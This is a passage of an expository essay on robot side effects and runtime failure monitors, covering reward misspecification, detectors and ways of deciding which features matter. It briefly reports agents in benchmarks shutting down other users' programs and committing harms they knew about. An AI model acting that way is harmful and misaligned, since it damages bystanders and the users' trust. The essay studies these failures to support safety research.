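The running total takes time to build up. Nasvytis and colleagues tested DEXTER on sensor noise that became correlated over time without getting any larger. In a pole-balancing task, DEXTER took between 13 and 23 steps on average to raise an alarm. In a simulated robot arm, which has more state dimensions, the averages ranged from 12 to 197 steps, in episodes of only about 200. The researchers suggest that selecting the relevant features could make DEXTER more efficient in such environments, but someone would then have to decide which features are relevant, even though the detector was built to watch them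 all.

### Watching the cost of the task

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) makes the most thorough case for a narrow detector. Its detector is meant to raise an alarm only when a change in the environment makes the robot worse at its task, so it measures how badly the robot performs rather than how unusual the environment looks.

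Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, which the robot can measure when the run ends. A robot arm that picks up mugs, for instance, has a cost of 0 if it lifts the mug properly and 1 if it fails. The researchers train the robot in $m$ environments and calculate a ceiling on its average cost:

$$\overline{C} = C_S + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}.$$

Here $C_S$ is the average cost in the training environments. $P_0$ is a probability distribution over policies that the researchers choose before training, $P$ is the distribution that training produces, and $D_2$ measures how far apart the two are. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot's true average cost is at most $\overline{C}$ over all environments from the same source as the training ones, including those it has not yet encountered. With more training environments, $\overline{C}$ gets closer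 to $C_S$.

The robot then makes $n$ runs in the new environment, with an average cost of $C_{S'}$. The detector raises an alarm if

$$C_{S'} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - \overline{C} > 0.$$

The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of runs. Farid and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most $\delta + \delta'$, a limit the user chooses.

Training an arm on 500 simulated mugs gave a ceiling of 0.1. The arm then had to pick up bowls. If it fails with three bowls out of four, the left side of the inequality at a false-alarm limit of 5% is 0.75 − 0.63 − 0.10 = 0.02, which is just enough for an alarm. In the experiments, the detector flagged bowls after four trials in simulation and three with a real arm, and it did not flag new mugs.

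A drone test compared this method with detectors that react to irrelevant change. The drone's cost was 1 if it touched an obstacle and fell to 0 if it stayed at least half a metre from all of them. The researchers changed the layout to four randomly placed obstacles, but the average cost stayed almost the same as in training. Two standard detectors, which rely on how strongly the drone's network favours one manoeuvre over the others, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost-based detector flagged 0.1%.

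Measuring results can also reveal a cause that no sensor picks up. When the researchers pointed a fan at the real drone, its depth images did not show the wind, so a detector that relied only on the network's output could not have reacted. The cost-based detector raised an alarm at the highest wind speed because the drone's cost had risen.

This approach is weak because it uses the proxy's own cost. If a robot flattens flowers on the way to its target and arrives on time, its cost is the same as if it had spared them. Farid and colleagues define a harmful change as one that raises the expected cost, so flattening the flowers doesn't count as harmful. The result is worse with Alice's proxy, which scores driving through the lava at 6 and the safe detour at 2. A detector that monitors this score will treat lava as an improvement as long as the robot survives the crossing.

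A designer could give the detector a different cost from the one used in training. The mathematics only requires the cost to be a number between 0 and 1, so it could include every visible change to the garden. But somebody would then have to decide which changes count, just as with an impact penalty.

The alarm also comes late. At the 5% setting used for the bowls, a single failure cannot trigger it, because the allowance for one run is about 1.27 and the cost cannot exceed 1. This delay is acceptable if the robot drops a mug, but not if lava destroys the robot, because there will be no second run. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has to incur costs before it can detect a change, and suggest using predicted costs instead. Predicted costs could trigger the alarm in time, but only for harm that the cost includes.

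### The same facts in different units

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that even if a detector learned exactly how often every state occurs, which states it flagged as rarest would depend on how somebody chose to describe them. The detector would therefore still need a judgement about relevance, even if false alarms did no harm.

Many detectors use probability density, which measures how tightly the data cluster around a value. If a function $f$ converts one description $x$ into another without losing information, the density changes according to

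$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x) \right|^{-1}.$$

Where the conversion spreads values apart, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises.

Suppose a robot takes between 1 and 10 seconds to cross a metre of ground, with every time in that range equally likely. One engineer records the time, another the speed and a third the square of the time. Each can work out the others' numbers exactly, so all three have the same information.

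| Description | Density at the fastest crossing (1 second) | Density at the slowest crossing (10 seconds) | Which looks more unusual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.11 | 0.11 | Neither |
| Speed | 0.11 | 11.1 | The fastest |
| Time squared | 0.056 | 0.0056 | The slowest |

More data would not settle the disagreement, because all three densities are exactly right.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change in how states are described can make their densities equal practically any set of scores, and so rank the states in practically any order. This holds even if the description contains only information that matters for the task, so discarding irrelevant features first does not avoid the problem. A detector that watches every feature therefore still depends on a choice about how to measure each one.

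The proof shows that density-based detectors have no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. Engineers do not normally pick descriptions to fool their own detectors. The proof also assumes that every possible state has positive density. If the lava indicator could only read 0 in normal conditions, a reading of 1 would be impossible under any reversible description, so a detector could always flag it. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real data separate possible from impossible states so cleanly, since even slight noise makes every image possible.

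One remedy is to divide the density of normal states by the density of a second distribution that represents abnormal states. Changing how states are described multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the designer has to guess what abnormal states look like, and Alice's guess would not have included lava.

This resembles the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original version in 1969 as the logical problem of how a program reasoning about an action can infer that most things stay as they were, without a separate rule for each. Philosophers later used the name for the broader problem of deciding what one may ignore without first examining it. In a story by Daniel Dennett, a robot has to get its battery out of a room with a bomb in it, but the bomb goes off while the robot is still working through irrelevant consequences of its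 plan.

A novelty detector can compare thousands of readings with their usual ranges in a fraction of a second, but judging the differences it finds is harder. Discarding features in advance means deciding whether they are relevant before any hazard has appeared. Judging each difference as it comes up avoids this, but takes time and requires some standard of harm. A practical compromise is to start with a broad check that takes little compute and examine closely only what it flags.

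### What an alarm costs

Whether a false-alarm rate is too high depends on what the robot does when an alarm goes off. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a detector by its effect on the whole robot. A simple count of missed objects gives the same weight to an unfamiliar bird far away and a nearby tree, although a delivery drone that fails to recognise the bird will probably be unaffected and one that fails to recognise the tree may crash.

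They also point out that a detector needs a safe fallback, because a robot always has to do something. Landing is a sensible response for a drone in trouble, unless it is above a busy road. A robot can also trigger fewer alarms by staying in familiar conditions, for example by avoiding sharp manoeuvres where it has little data.

This is good advice for harms that somebody has already thought of. It helps less with omitted features, because the engineer has to decide which consequences of a missed detection to track. For example, a measure of how well the drone lands doesn't include what it lands on.

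In Alice's grid, the threshold for responding to an alarm depends on how many points the response loses. If the chance that an unfamiliar cell is lava is $p$, the direct route is worth $6 - 100p$ on average and the detour is worth 2, so the robot should take the detour when $p$ is above 4%. Suppose it can also ask Alice what the cell is, for a penalty of 0.1 points. Asking beats driving straight on whenever $p$ is above about 0.1%, so it would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 900 were real. A detector with too many false alarms to justify a detour could therefore still be useful for deciding when to ask.

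The robot doesn't know that lava is worth −100, so to make this calculation it would need a rough assumption about how bad an unknown thing could be, much like the wide prior in inverse reward design. The penalty for asking also rises above 0.1 points if Alice gets a question every five seconds, because she will stop reading them. Choosing questions carefully, as in active inverse reward design, would help.

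Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping and doesn't require anyone's attention, but it is useful only if something can judge the situation in the meantime. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system built on this principle. In one example, a drone's landing pad is covered in burning debris, but the drone could land perfectly as measured by the position and speed it tracks.

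AESOP has a fast stage and a slow one. In the fast stage, which can run 20 times a second, a small language model turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the system compares this list with those from earlier, uneventful flights. If none is similar enough, the drone restricts itself to paths from which it can still carry on or switch to a fallback, such as landing in a field. A larger language model then processes a description of the scene and classifies the anomaly as dangerous or not. The planner allows for the longest time this model might take.

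A false alarm in AESOP briefly limits the drone's movement, so the fast stage can be sensitive. Neither stage depends on the drone's designed reward. The system can still fail if the description leaves out the fire, or if the larger model wrongly classifies the fire as unimportant.

### Several detectors at once

The two-stage image detector, which combined general features with those of a classifier, suggests another compromise. A designer could use a separate detector for each kind of feature and set stricter thresholds where the possible harm is greater.

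Suppose that 10 of the 100 features in the earlier example could signal serious harm. The designer could give those 10 features 90% of the total false-alarm allowance and divide the rest among the other 90. The chance of catching a shift of three standard deviations would rise from 24% to 45% in the dangerous features and fall to 11% in the others. This is a sensible trade if the designer has picked the right 10, but Alice would have put lava among the other 90 or left it off the list entirely.

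How the designer combines the detectors also matters. If either of two detectors can raise an alarm alone, the combined false-alarm rate is at most the sum of their individual rates, so two detectors at 1% give at most 2%. If both have to agree, the combined rate is at most 1%, but either one can block a correct alarm from the other.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only when two detectors both give high readings over a short period. One detects unfamiliar observations. The other measures the robot's uncertainty about what to do next by generating many possible actions and checking how widely they are scattered. FIPER requires both because robots can often cope with new situations, and an alarm for each would be a nuisance. It distinguished real failures from harmless novelty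 better than earlier methods in five simulated and real environments.

Requiring both detectors to agree is the wrong rule for an omitted feature, though. A robot that has no reason to avoid lava may drive onto it without hesitation. The observation detector might register something new, but the action detector would find nothing unusual, so no alarm would be raised.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that also combines two signals. It checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent and asks a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, whether the task is progressing. These signals complement each other well for detecting a failed task, but neither measures damage to anything else.

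### Robot monitors in 2026

Research on monitoring now focuses on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The best monitors have fairly low false-alarm rates, mostly because they track signals tied to the task.

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures which objects in the image influence the robot's next action. It sorts them into four groups: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competitor, everything else, and the robot's own gripper. Its monitor compares how attention moves among these groups with how it moves in a successful run, and stops the robot if the difference stays large for three seconds. In simulated kitchen tasks with four different models, it stopped 87–100% of failed runs and 3–5% of successful ones. The typical stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second run. In most of the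 failures it didn't catch, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use a simpler signal, task progress. Their monitor estimates progress from a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the task falls behind schedule. With false alarms in 5% of successful simulated runs, it caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

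Their comparison also supports the complaint about harmless novelty. Two visual-novelty monitors separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of about 0.88 on tasks they had trained on, but only about 0.67 on unseen tasks, presumably because everything looked new whether or not the robot was failing. The progress monitor stayed at about 0.90.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a monitor to recognise the steps just before a failure. It reached an AUROC of 0.972 on failed runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. But when the view was unobstructed, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of those 100 runs. Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same runs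 in which they counted the warnings, so the figure is not an estimate for new runs. It still illustrates how a monitor can raise several alarms over a whole run even when few individual steps exceed the threshold.

Thresholds can also stop working when conditions change, which is when monitoring matters most. A monitor that raises false alarms in 5% of runs in a tidy laboratory may have a very different rate in a cluttered kitchen. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trains the monitor and sets its threshold on deliberately altered runs, with extra objects in the scene or a reworded instruction. This improved detection for all the robot models tested, in simulation and on real hardware.

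One comparison between SAFECAST and an older method shows how hard it can be to beat a monitor that flags everything. It used the F1 score, which is high when a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. With one model on a real robot, the older method scored 0.41 and SAFECAST scored 0.54, but predicting failure on every run scored 0.73. The robot failed so often that a constant alarm was usually right. SAFECAST beat the constant alarm in the other three comparisons.

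All these monitors look for failure at the assigned task, so their false-alarm rates don't show how often they would raise false alarms if they also watched for side effects. Darwish and colleagues saw side effects in a separate test with 87 unusual instructions. In 13 runs, the robot created a hazard nobody had asked for, such as tipping over a wine bottle or leaving a stove on. It also failed to follow the instruction in each of those runs, so a task monitor would still have had a failure to detect.

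A robot that does the job but breaks something on the way is harder to catch. OGAM sets its thresholds from runs that reached the goal, and the progress monitor learns what is normal from successful demonstrations. Any damage in those runs will look normal, like the vase that the robot broke on every training run.

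## Who decides which features are relevant?

To catch damage that a monitor has learned to classify as normal, a designer has to add the features that matter to somebody, and which features she adds depends on whose interests she considers.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe cars that splash pedestrians and one that swerved left and right several times to find its position in the lane, which can startle the driver. For the swerving car, "relevant" can mean at least four things.

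| Feature | Relevant to the proxy reward? | To the designer's intended reward? | To the user? | To bystanders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Swerving within the lane | No | Probably | Yes | Sometimes |
| Splashing pedestrians | No | Only if she cares about pedestrians | Hardly | Yes |

Designers and users can differ about which features are relevant, even when the designer means well. In South Korea, a woman was sleeping on the floor, as presumably few of the developers did, when a robot vacuum cleaner mistook her hair for dust and locked onto it. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia, and they count cultural differences between developers and users among the reasons side effects escape testing.

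Bystanders can also be people the agent never meets. *ClashBench* (2026) gives coding agents a harmless task on a computer where an ordinary program is already running and competing for the same resources. An agent that shuts down the program may please its user while harming people who relied on that program.

### Retreating to the intended reward

A detector that monitors only the features relevant to the proxy reward can miss lava. A defender of narrow detectors can answer that a detector should instead monitor the features relevant to the intended reward, which include lava.

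This reply is correct but hard to use, because nobody has written down the intended reward and somebody would have to list the features it depends on. If Alice could make that list, she could compare it with her proxy and add whatever was missing. She would therefore have to think of the missing features before she could build the detector that was supposed to help her with them.

The problem is not quite circular, because knowing that a feature matters takes less knowledge than knowing how much it matters. A designer may be sure that noise at night matters without knowing how many minutes of delay to accept for a quiet house. She could leave noise out of the reward, monitor it, and decide what to do when an alarm goes off. But monitoring doesn't help with lava, because Alice could have fixed the reward as soon as she thought of lava.

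A better way out is to look for evidence of what matters outside the designer's memory.

### Disagreement between plausible rewards

Inverse reward design leaves the robot with a range of rewards that Alice might have intended. The robot can treat a state as relevant when those rewards disagree about it. One simple measure is

$$D(s) = \max_w w^\top \phi(s) - \min_w w^\top \phi(s),$$

where $w$ runs over the plausible weights and $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$. If the lava weight could be −10, 0 or +10 and each step costs 1, a step onto lava is worth −11, −1 or +9, so $D$ is 20. A step onto dirt is worth −1 under every plausible reward, so $D$ is 0.

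The disagreement $D$ can be large even for a familiar object. For example, a robot that carries coffee may have passed a laptop in every demonstration and still be unable to infer how much the owner minds.

The method needs a state description that includes the hazard and a prior that allows for the hazard being bad. The prior raises the question of relevance again. If every untested feature gets the same wide range of weights, the robot rates a leaf on its wheel as risky as lava and again flags everything new. Someone who narrows the range for leaves has already decided that leaves don't matter.

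Looking for disagreement among the plausible rewards also misses features that they all get wrong in the same way, such as the vase that Alice never noticed the robot breaking. Every plausible reward is a guess about what Alice wants, so a neighbour's flowers count as relevant only if Alice might care about them.

### What people have already arranged

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for inferring what people want from the state of an environment when a robot arrives. People have usually been acting in the environment before then, so its state reflects their preferences. For example, a vase that has survived for years in a busy house is evidence that somebody has been careful with it.

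Suppose a shortcut in Alice's hall runs through the spot where the vase stands. If she didn't mind breaking the vase, she would take the shortcut on half of her trips, and the vase would survive ten trips with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If she did mind, she would always walk around it. An intact vase after ten trips is therefore about 1,000 times as likely if Alice minds. A robot that first thought both equally likely should be 99.9% sure that she minds after seeing the vase intact.

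In general, the probability of the present state $s_0$ under reward weights $\theta$ is

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \theta),$$

where $\tau$ runs over all the histories that could have led to $s_0$. The program searches for the weights that best explain the present state, then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer specified.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a robot could infer a person's unstated preferences from the present state of small grid worlds. A robot rewarded only for reaching a purple door walked around a vase, and in another world it avoided stepping on a moving toy train. A robot penalized for any change from the starting state broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In a third world, the train needed a new battery to keep running. One battery was already gone and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that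 the person wanted it to run and delivered another battery. Robots using either of two impact penalties avoided the delivery as a side effect and let the train stop. A robot can therefore also use the present state to infer which side effects are welcome.

People's surroundings contain evidence of their preferences from before the robot's training, which makes this evidence a useful complement to inverse reward design. The vases in Alice's house show that she cares about them, even if she never noticed the robot breaking one. A footpath that bends around a patch of lava would be similar evidence.

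The method fails for a vase that was never in danger. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, it would have survived whether she cared about it or not, so the robot learned almost nothing and broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it considered routes that would have passed the vase and therefore avoided it. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the air although they never put it there, so a robot could not infer this preference from their actions.

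The method needs hand-coded features and a known model of how the world changes, because otherwise the robot can't tell what people arranged from what happened by itself. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used learned models instead and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. However, their result concerns learning a task, not avoiding side effects.

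The state of the world also reflects the wishes of everyone who had a chance to arrange it, including bystanders. A tended flower bed next door is evidence of what the neighbour wants. But the program assumes that a single person arranged everything, so it would attribute the flower bed to Alice.

### Asking what the robot may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the robot asks its user which features it may change. It sorts features into free ones, which it may change; locked ones, which it must leave alone; and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until the user gives permission.

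Asking about every feature would exhaust the user, so the robot first works out which features are worth asking about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh call an unknown feature relevant if, under some possible set of permissions, the robot's best plan would change it. In their example, a robot has to reach a switch and turn it off. The fastest route would dirty a carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the robot could open a door and then either push one of two boxes aside or walk around them. The carpet, that door and those two boxes are relevant. A third box and another door are not, because the best plan would never change them, whatever the user allows.

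Relevance in this sense depends on what the robot would do, not on what anyone values, so the robot can compute it without knowing the intended reward. The user then supplies the values. This nearly removes the circularity, at least for features the robot's software already contains.

If the robot may ask only a few questions, it chooses those with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked about something else. Suppose permission to cross the carpet would save 6 minutes, permission to open the door would save 4, and the robot has one question. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most 4 minutes, which happens when crossing the carpet is forbidden but opening the door would have been allowed. If it asks about the door, it could lose 6, so it asks about the carpet. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*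 (2020), the robot keeps asking until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

The method needs a complete list of features and a correct model of how each action changes them. The robot can't ask about an effect it doesn't predict, and it has no reason to protect a feature that isn't on the list. Alice's robot could ask about lava only if its model predicted that lava would change something, such as whether the robot still works. The robot also asks only the user, who may willingly let it damage the neighbour's flower bed.

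### Common sense from language models

Language models have learned from much text about what people object to, so they might recognise a hazard that no designer listed. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to pick out relevant features. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. The language model reads an instruction and marks the numbers that are relevant to it. Training then discourages the learned reward from depending on the other numbers.

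| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that mattered | Share of numbers that mattered that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague, such as "Stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, clarified with the help of a demonstration | 71% | 88% |

The perfect score for clear instructions is only partly reassuring, because features that an instruction omits can still matter. For "Stay away from the laptop", the correct marks cover only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop. A detector that relied on these marks would ignore the person's position, so it would miss a mug of hot coffee passing close to the person's face. Choosing features by their relevance to a proxy reward has the same problem, since it excludes whatever the reward omits.

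One could ask the language model a broader question, such as what might go wrong. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models notice unstated requirements. They start from a question that spread on social media in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models said to walk, although the car has to be there. Across 14 models and a wide range of everyday questions with a hidden requirement, accuracy averaged 84%. It fell to 62% when an object had to be at the destination, as the car does.

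The models also made the opposite mistake. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny edit removed the hidden requirement, for example by replacing a heavy couch with a lamp. Ten models, as they stood in July 2026, still acted as if the requirement applied in 12–39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, told the two versions apart about as well as people did. Of twelve combinations of special prompt and model, only one gave a reliable improvement, and it was small.

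Agents face a harder version of the problem because they may have to look for the relevant fact. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks with unstated requirements. For example, an agent that forwards a project's emails to a new vendor should first remove internal comments about pricing. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks. This probably understates everyday performance, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. Models commonly failed by acting without checking information available on the phone.

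Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the requirements reflect their own perspectives and may not match what people in other cultures or age groups expect. The scores therefore measure how well models match a few people's judgments of what is relevant.

An agent may recognise a hazard and still not avoid it. *SEAM* (2026) sets tasks in which two harmless facts combine into a danger, such as an allergic reaction or an interaction between medicines. According to its subtitle, computer-using agents know about the harm and commit it anyway. This is a reason to give the judgement to a separate monitor that can stop the agent.

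A language model would miss a hazard or any other feature left out of the description it is given, whether in words or images. It would also miss a danger that people rarely write about, or a private attachment, such as to a chipped mug that belonged to somebody's grandmother.

### Adding other people's futures to the reward

Amodei and colleagues remarked that side effects stand in for what people really care about, which is harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, take this as their starting point. They have the robot consider how its actions affect what others can expect afterwards. When the robot's task ends in state $s'$, its reward is

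$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V) \, V(s').$$

- $r_1$ is the ordinary task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Before the task ends, the robot gets only $\alpha_1 r_1$.
- $V(s')$ is the total reward that somebody else can expect to collect if the robot leaves the world in state $s'$.
- $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right description of that person's prospects.
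- $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the robot cares about its own task and about others, and $\gamma$ discounts the future.

A broken vase lowers the robot's reward if it lowers the future reward somebody can expect, even though the robot's reward has no term for vases. Attainable utility preservation also uses future rewards, but only those the robot itself could earn.

The worst-case variant replaces the average over $V$ with its lowest value among those with a probability above zero:

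$$\min_{V:\, P(V)>0} V(s').$$

Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that gives each person a separate weight, and another that counts losses to others but not gains.

Even a small weight on another agent's interests can prevent much of the harm to that agent. In one simulation, a robot and another agent need the same key. If the robot puts no weight on the other agent, it leaves with the key, and the other agent scores −123. With a weight between about 0.011 and 1, the robot returns the key on its way out, which lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 90. With a weight above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, which lowers its own score by 9 points and raises the other agent's by 98.

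Too much consideration for one party can hurt another. In a second simulation, a robot and two other agents are heading for an exit, and one of the others loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. If the robot gives the garden's owner no weight, it takes the shortcut through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer route too.

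Judging an action by its average effect on people rather than its worst effect on anyone can reverse a decision. Suppose a delivery robot can leave the road and take a shortcut. Compared with staying on the road, the shortcut is worth +6 to the user, +2 to a neighbour who gets a quieter street, and −5 to a neighbour whose garden the robot crosses. The average is +1, which favours the shortcut, but the worst case is −5, which favours the road.

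| Rule | Calculation | Score | Take the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User only | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Sum over all three | 6 + 2 − 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Worst outcome for any of the three | min(6, 2, −5) | −5 | No |
| Task reward plus the neighbours' worst case, with a weight of 1 | 6 − 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Task reward plus the neighbours' worst case, with a weight of 2 | 6 − 10 | −4 | No |

The sum allows the shortcut, but the pure worst case forbids it. The worst-case formula in *Be Considerate* also includes the task reward, so it forbids the shortcut only if the weight on others is above 1.2.

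Both simple rules have awkward consequences. A sum lets a big enough convenience for the user outweigh any loss to the neighbour. The pure worst-case rule forbids any action that leaves someone worse off, so it would rule out the shortcut even if the garden's owner lost only 0.1.

The sum also counts everyone's points equally. If the garden's owner used a scale twice as large, −5 would become −10 and the sum would fall from 3 to −2. Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and offer no general solution. They also leave open how to get realistic estimates of other people's prospects. Somebody has to decide whose prospects to include, and a neighbour who is left out has no more influence on the robot than lava did when Alice's reward omitted it.

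### Responsibility and consent

One view is that the people who design or operate a system should decide which features are relevant, because they are responsible for the harm it does. Bystanders can be hard to identify in advance, they may disagree, and some have reason to exaggerate their losses. A robot that weighs everybody's interests may also do things its user never asked for, such as building a fence. A boundary that one responsible party sets is at least easy to check. *Task Success Is Not Enough* sets the boundary at what the user has authorised, so a program can detect violations without judging how harmful they are.

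The opposing view is that the people who bear the side effects must have a say, because they are the ones the proxy reward leaves out. Users who dislike what a robot does can complain or stop buying it, which gives the designer a reason to correct the reward. A pedestrian splashed by a car is not a customer and may never find out who made it. Features that matter only to bystanders are therefore likely to stay omitted the longest. A rule based on the user's authorisation does not protect bystanders, because a user can authorise harm to somebody else.

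Related work on language models favours including more people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should be able to represent diverse human values, and *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents its approach as one way to do so. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a new formula for combining people's views is not enough without an explanation of what makes the combination legitimate. This objection applies to the delivery robot, since the garden's owner loses if the robot uses the sum rather than the worst case, and can reasonably ask who chose the rule.

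The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an operator can be fully liable for a robot and still have a duty to ask the neighbours what it might damage. Fairness aside, the neighbours know things the designer doesn't, such as where they have just planted seedlings. Consulting them is especially easy to justify for a novelty detector, because a feature on its list can only trigger an alarm and doesn't determine what the robot should do next. Adding features does mean some extra false alarms, or stricter thresholds for the other features. The real conflict comes after an alarm, if the user still wants the shortcut and the neighbour still objects.
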